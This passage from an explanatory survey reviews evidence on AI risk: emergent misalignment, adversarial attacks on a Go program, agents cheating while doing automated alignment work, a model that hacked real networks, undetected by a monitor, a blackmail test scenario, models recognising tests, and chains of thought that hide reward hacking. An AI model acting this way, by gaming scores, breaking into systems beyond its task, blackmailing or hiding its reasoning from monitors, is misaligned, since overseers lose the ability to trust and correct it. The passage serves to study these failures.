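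Users could see the decline from outside. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had started editing code sooner, after less research. Better models may make this kind of bug easier to catch. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the related code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The instruction to write less lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, although several weeks of testing had shown no loss. Such a small drop is hard to distinguish from chance. If a model's true success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a developer who tests each version on a separate random sample of tasks needs about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

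### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws without telling the user. They asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance because they expressed hostility to people or gave dangerous advice, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

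Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither had this effect, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. It also mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after reinforcement learning and with several other datasets, and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the share of misaligned answers ranged from 16.67% to 35% across models and subjects.

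The effect may be less mysterious than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 prompts were to the average training example in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got a more harmful answer. This figure looks somewhat better because it comes from the layer of the network with the strongest correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

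If this holds up, developers could predict some side effects before they train a model. But Li and colleagues found that changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. So developers would have to consider the format of their data as well as its content.

Repairs can depend on such details too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Training on 40 good examples seemed to fix the model and make it resistant to later bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They used only one base model, but their result shows how a developer could think a repair will last when it depends on an incidental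 feature of the training data.

Emergent misalignment supports the concern that training can produce tendencies nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that AI systems pursue their own aims, because these experiments mostly measured answers to single questions. A model can give a hostile answer without having a plan that lasts beyond the conversation.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

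A system can be far better than people on average and still have a serious weakness that ordinary use doesn't reveal. KataGo, a Go program, plays better than any human. In a paper first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. Their program didn't play Go well in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

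The attacker won by getting KataGo to surround a small group of stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring that KataGo's stones had formed, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People can learn this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer during play.

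In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the repaired program:

| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different network design | 78% |

Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but none withstood the new attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring strategy, so the programs hadn't learned a general defence against it.

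These results offer some hope to people facing a hostile machine, because a machine with superhuman skill can still have exploitable weaknesses. But the researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a program against it over a huge number of games, and a machine that was trying to take power probably wouldn't allow that. The failed repairs also suggest that safety training may remove the examples of bad behaviour that developers know about but leave close variants.

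### Repairs by automated researchers

The best evidence that developers can correct trained models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the results. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

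They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

According to Anthropic, the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a score of 1.0. An improvement from 0.60 to 0.90, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The improvements carried over to a test that the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly carried over to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

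The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 safety researchers who had up to eight hours each. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 percentage points, the best score would typically be about 5 points too high. Agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

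In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released after full safety training closed 72%. This suggests that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, at least for measurable faults.

The agents could work on a fault without finding its cause, by trying hundreds of changes and keeping whatever raised the score. This method needs good tests, and when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it updated GPT-4o, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. Even where tests exist, closing 26% of the gap leaves most of the fault in place.

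*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research can't be scored this easily. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents noticed. Developers would then wrongly believe the next model was safe. This could happen even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work.

### What clean tests can prove

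A series of tests without a failure sets a limit on how often failures are likely to happen. As in LeCun's argument about long outputs, a system that fails with probability *p* on each trial passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that would still give the system a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

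This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be lower or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Running many trials is practical for short answers but time-consuming for long tasks. The runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations in 2026 each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. At 20 hours each, 300 such runs would take 6,000 hours of agent time, and someone would have to check what the agents had done.

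The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. The Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. If no test includes such a session, even a million clean trials provide no evidence about the bug. An opponent makes the problem worse by looking for conditions in which the system fails, as the Go attackers did. A takeover attempt would also happen in conditions that no test had fully reproduced, since developers can't test a model by giving it real power over a country.

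### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and conversation records from both. Given one random example from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

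Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it treats a situation as real. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of trials. The model would have about a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, and if it did, developers would calculate an upper bound of 1%, when the rate in real use was 5%. For their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected training methods that made a model better at recognising tests.

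Models can make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic first explained the break-ins by saying that Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the record of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task.

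Anthropic searched its training data and past models for the origin of this biased reasoning but found no single cause. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. None had included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

In the researchers' simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to real use.

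Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to avoid oversight. But it based this conclusion partly on the models' written reasoning, which isn't always reliable. When Anthropic ran a new monitoring system on the record of the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor treated the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning, and didn't flag the attack.

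## Looking inside trained models

A developer can record every number that a model calculates while it answers a question, whereas no neuroscientist can record a living brain so completely. Working out what the numbers represent is the hard part. Interpretability researchers attempt this by studying what a trained network computes and how that produces its output. Their work could reveal a goal that a model hides during tests, or show whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from memory.

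### A game board inside a text predictor

Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read one fact from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used probes on Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as C4, from 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules or any description of the board. The model's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

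Memorization can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. In games it had never seen, its top choice of move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The best probe was wrong about a square's contents (empty, black or white) 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network. This baseline is needed because a probe can do some of the calculation itself, so a low error rate alone wouldn't show that the model had computed the state of the board.

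A network can also contain information it never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the model finish its calculation. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error, based on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. It did just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, so it can't have been recalling similar games.

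Linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, had failed at first, with error rates above 20%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the later discovery that the network records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. The players alternate, so a disc that stays black switches category with every move. Linear probes worked once researchers looked for these categories. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information being probed for.

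In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one small model.

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), OthelloGPT first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to find legal moves. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that it does this with many separate rules about particular squares. A network can thus have an accurate model of a game without having found the short set of rules that a person would learn.

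### Reverse engineering a small network

Probes show what information a network contains but not how the network calculates it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network performs a whole calculation. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Their version used 113 hours instead of 12, and the network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those first and learned to solve the others only much later.

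The network had turned addition into rotation. It represented each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 360°/113, and combined two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*

It then scored each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. If *w* is 360°/113, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore added the scores for several values of *w*. Different wrong answers score close to 1 for different values of *w*, and only the correct answer scores 1 for all of them. When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the activations that carried these angles, the network lost its ability to add.

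Nobody had taught the network this method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that small changes in a network's design or starting parameters can make it learn a different method for the same task, so researchers may have to repeat the analysis for each new network. The largest language models are also roughly a million times the size of this network.

### Splitting activations into concepts

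In a large network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept is a direction on a plane and the directions are 120° apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, so the active concept is easy to identify. When two are active, the reading along each one's direction is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

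A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts, which researchers call features. It is a second network that rebuilds the activations *x* from a long list of feature strengths *f*, and its training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × Σ*f*

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt version, and *λ* sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then label a feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

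In October 2023, Anthropic used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024 it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned this feature up far enough, the model claimed to be the bridge, which showed that a feature can influence what a model writes.

### From Dallas to Austin

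Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features combine to produce an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable copy of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of others, and drew the strongest connections as an attribution graph. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

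One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". An answer memorised from similar sentences would not have depended on the Texas features. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

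Other evidence suggests that silent reasoning of this kind is patchy. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which require a model to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. They found strong evidence of both steps for some types of question, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step.

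Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model was planning only a few words ahead, and they found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a system trained to predict the next token can't plan beyond it.

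### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models do much of their flexible reasoning through a small set of activations linked to words the model could say. They compare this set with the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when many specialised processes can share it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

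To find these activations, they measured how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, from which the model calculates its token probabilities. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Here *h* is the list of activations at a given layer. Multiplying *h* by *J*, and then by the model's output weights, ranks every token by how strongly those activations dispose the model to output it, now or later. The averaging separates words the model could output if asked from words it is about to output in one particular text.

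When researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new word in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

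These word-like activations account for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activity. To find out whether the rest mattered to the reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues split each hidden concept into its word-like part and the remainder. Swapping only the word-like part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when they prevented the change from spreading to the word-like part.

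Much of what a model does bypasses the workspace. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the whole workspace hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions but reduced it almost to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

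The method is also useful in safety tests. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the words that ranked high included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the words that marked the scenario as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. If the suppression made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in that group would be about 1 in 10,000.

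The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. Its good behaviour in the original test therefore depended partly, though not mainly, on recognising the test. This causal evidence supports the worry that a model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the workspace, as fluent Spanish did. Their method can also identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two words. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. Anthropic revised its paper partly in response to their questions, which probably improved the paper but makes the commentary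 less of an independent test.

### What remains of the surface-pattern claim

The intervention experiments count heavily against the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" idea, in which surface patterns explain everything a model does. Changing Othello-GPT's internal record of one disc made it predict the legal moves for a board it had never encountered, which shouldn't happen if it relied only on which moves tend to follow which.

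*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a creature that overhears a game of Othello and calls out legal moves. A listener might suspect a trick until he finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. If moving a seed changes the creature's next call, the creature must be using the grid.

An internal board is itself a pattern extracted from data, as a defender of the parrot idea could point out. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that the patterns are superficial, and without that claim, it no longer follows that models must fail wherever a task requires a hidden fact about the world.

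The evidence still supports the weaker claim that models often rely on shortcuts. Claude, for example, had a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The taxi model's routes implied streets that don't exist, although Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map of Manhattan's intersections inside it. An inner model of the world makes success on unfamiliar tasks possible but doesn't guarantee it. Critics of the takeover premises therefore can't rule out broad ability by pointing to next-token prediction, and supporters of those premises still have to show how far a particular model's understanding extends.

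### What the methods miss

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples were successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. The method also takes as given which earlier words the network attends to, so it can't explain why it attends to them.

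Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some of their strongest supporters. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they could help detect requests for harmful help, including requests disguised with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. Linear probes were nearly perfect. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

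The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still considers them useful for exploration. The autoencoders had revealed, for instance, that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could tell them apart without recognising harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also match autoencoders at spotting poor data.

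Linear probes can't fully replace autoencoders, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Probes therefore suit known problems such as harmful requests. Autoencoders are supposed to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which developers would need to do to discover an unexpected aim. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of them. Real models may differ from this data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

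Cost and secrecy limit who can do this work. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed that the expense of training a full set of autoencoders had restricted research outside industry, and released a set for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Outsiders can't do the same for Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because the companies keep the parameters secret. The analysis is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed one to two hours to understand the graph for one prompt, so 1,000 prompts would take a researcher roughly six months to a year of full-time work. AI agents could speed this up, but people would then have to trust the agents' interpretations.

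### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought takes far less work than interpreting its activations, but it is useful for oversight only if the text reflects what led to the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought reveal what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains were longer on average than its faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the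 omissions.

Researchers trained models in settings where a planted flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how one unfaithful chain of thought arose. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do unaided, ending in multiplication by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote 0.8 as its intermediate result. The text looked like ordinary working, but the attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. The model also misdescribed its method for adding 36 and 59. One internal route estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, but when asked, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

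These tasks are a hard test of faithfulness, because a model can take a hint or add two small numbers without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that models could solve only by writing out the steps, and found that models could hide their intentions only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. The workspace experiments fit this result. Suppressing the workspace harmed Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it wrote out its working, so Claude was doing part of the calculation in the text.

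A long, complicated plan would therefore be harder to keep out of the written reasoning than a single biased choice. This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, and developers can also remove it by accident. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier ones.

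### Trust without understanding

The limits of these methods suggest an argument for caution:

1. Behaviour in tests doesn't settle how a model will behave in very different conditions.
2. Knowledge of its mechanism could fill the gap, but researchers understand only a small part of it.
3. Confident claims about what a model will do, or could never do, in such conditions therefore go beyond the evidence.

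The argument applies to a developer who declares a model safe because an inspection found nothing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that an inspection would detect such an aim with probability *d*. If the inspection finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining probability is

0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.1 × *d*)

The probability falls only to 7.7% with *d* = 25%, but to about 0.6% with *d* = 95%. These figures are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues likewise say of their own method that a failure to find problems would justify only a very modest reduction in the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

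The same argument applies to anyone who dismisses the danger because a model is "only predicting text". That is a claim about how the model works, and the first detailed studies of models' internals have found rhymes planned in advance and an internal representation of a game board. But opacity is not itself evidence of danger. Nobody can infer a secret plan from the fact that most of a network is unexplained, any more than they could from the unexplained parts of a weather model.

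People trust many things they don't understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without an agreed account of how they work, and people trust colleagues whose decisions hardly anyone could explain in terms of neurons. So trust doesn't require knowing the mechanism. The question is whether trust in AI systems can have another basis, as it does in these cases.

For medicines, the substitute is mainly controlled trials. A drug is the same molecule in a trial as in the pharmacy, and it can't detect that it is being tested. Regulators approve it for particular conditions and doses, and doctors report side effects afterwards. Even so, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Language models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. Companies also replace them every few months and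 sell them for almost any purpose, so evidence about one version and use may not apply to another.

The comparison with colleagues is closer, because people also behave better when they think someone is watching. But a colleague has a human mind, which makes his motives easier to guess, and he has usually done similar work for years. He can lose his job or go to prison, and he can't run as a thousand copies that all make the same mistake at once. AI systems are easier to examine in one respect, since a developer can restart a model from the same point many times and change one piece of evidence, or one concept inside the model, to see what difference it makes.

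Ordinary testing can justify letting a model translate a letter or draft code for review, where mistakes are limited and someone can correct them. It gives much less support for letting an agent control payments, or the computers it runs on, without anyone checking. A bank may similarly let a new clerk answer letters on the first day but require two signatures for a large transfer, however honest the clerk seems.

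## What experts believe and how their forecasts have fared

No test can show what AI systems will be able to do in five years, so people turn to expert opinion. But the main surveys asked about different kinds of machine, and one of the most quoted results is about AI methods rather than when such machines will arrive.

### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared it, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies. The AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij notes that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

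We can't infer from that answer when AGI will arrive, because new methods could appear at any time. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when developers had only just begun large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. According to The Decoder, the panel thought AI systems were poor at long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a humanlike memory for events. Models have since become better at long tasks, but they still don't learn continuously.

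The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

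These percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI was here or at most five years away, and 54 who thought it needed a breakthrough. That makes 122 answers from 103 respondents, so at least 19 people gave both. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. Some of the 76% in the AAAI survey may have had equally short timelines.

The sample was small. Even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

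### How the definition changes the date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at those venues.

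The researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2098.

The two dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. People may think only of ability when they imagine a machine doing a task, but of laws, habits and customers when they imagine it taking over an occupation.

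The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026, which use a third definition:

| Who answered, and when | What the machine must do | Result |
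|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
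| AI researchers, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 22% said it already existed |

The panel's date assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

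The panel members were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had already had trouble with a question of this type. An expert who predicts that 30% of the panel will describe progress as rapid doesn't necessarily see a 30% chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out this confusion, the institute corrected its wording of one result in *Introducing LEAP*.

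The panel's cost limit matters little for a takeover, because a system that was brilliant at hacking but cost ten times as much as a human expert would fail the panel's test and could still be dangerous.

### Where well-known researchers stand

Mint's *Future of AI* sorts experts into two camps. LeCun and others think humanlike intelligence is still a long way off, while Geoffrey Hinton, Amodei and others think AGI is a couple of years away. Individual statements are more varied:

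| Researcher | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Models trained only on text will never learn some basic facts about how objects move | Writers leave out what everyone knows from experience |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2024 | Understanding means being reliable in new situations | Altering familiar tasks makes models do worse |
| Gary Marcus, 2026 | Today's models don't have general intelligence | They can do well on tests without flexible, reliable competence |
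| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | AI may surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | Copies of a digital model can share what each one learns |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | Larger training runs have kept producing more capable models |
| Jakub Pachocki, October 2025 | Superintelligence may be less than a decade away | Better algorithms and longer reasoning keep adding abilities |
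| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI is probably three to five years away | Progress is fast, but models still lack long-term memory and good planning |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | Agents can't learn continually and have other weaknesses that will take years to fix |

Mitchell and Marcus mainly describe present systems, while Amodei and Pachocki predict future ones, so both pairs could be right. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accept much of the criticism of present systems but expect developers to overcome the weaknesses. The two disagree about how long this will take. LeCun, by contrast, thinks developers need a different kind of model, one that learns how the physical world works.

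Reports often drop the qualifications from experts' forecasts. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gives Amodei's prediction as "AGI likely by 2026–2027". In 2024, however, he wrote that powerful AI could also take much longer, and he avoided the term AGI. Hinton's range runs to 2043, so he doesn't clearly belong with those who expect AGI within a couple of years.

### Forecasts that were too slow

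In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament with 172 questions. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts in the field had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The superforecasters had given this event a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so their errors were about 0.95 and 0.84. A 50% guess would have scored 0.25. One surprise proves little, since a 2.3% event should happen about once in 43 cases, but other forecasts erred in the same direction.

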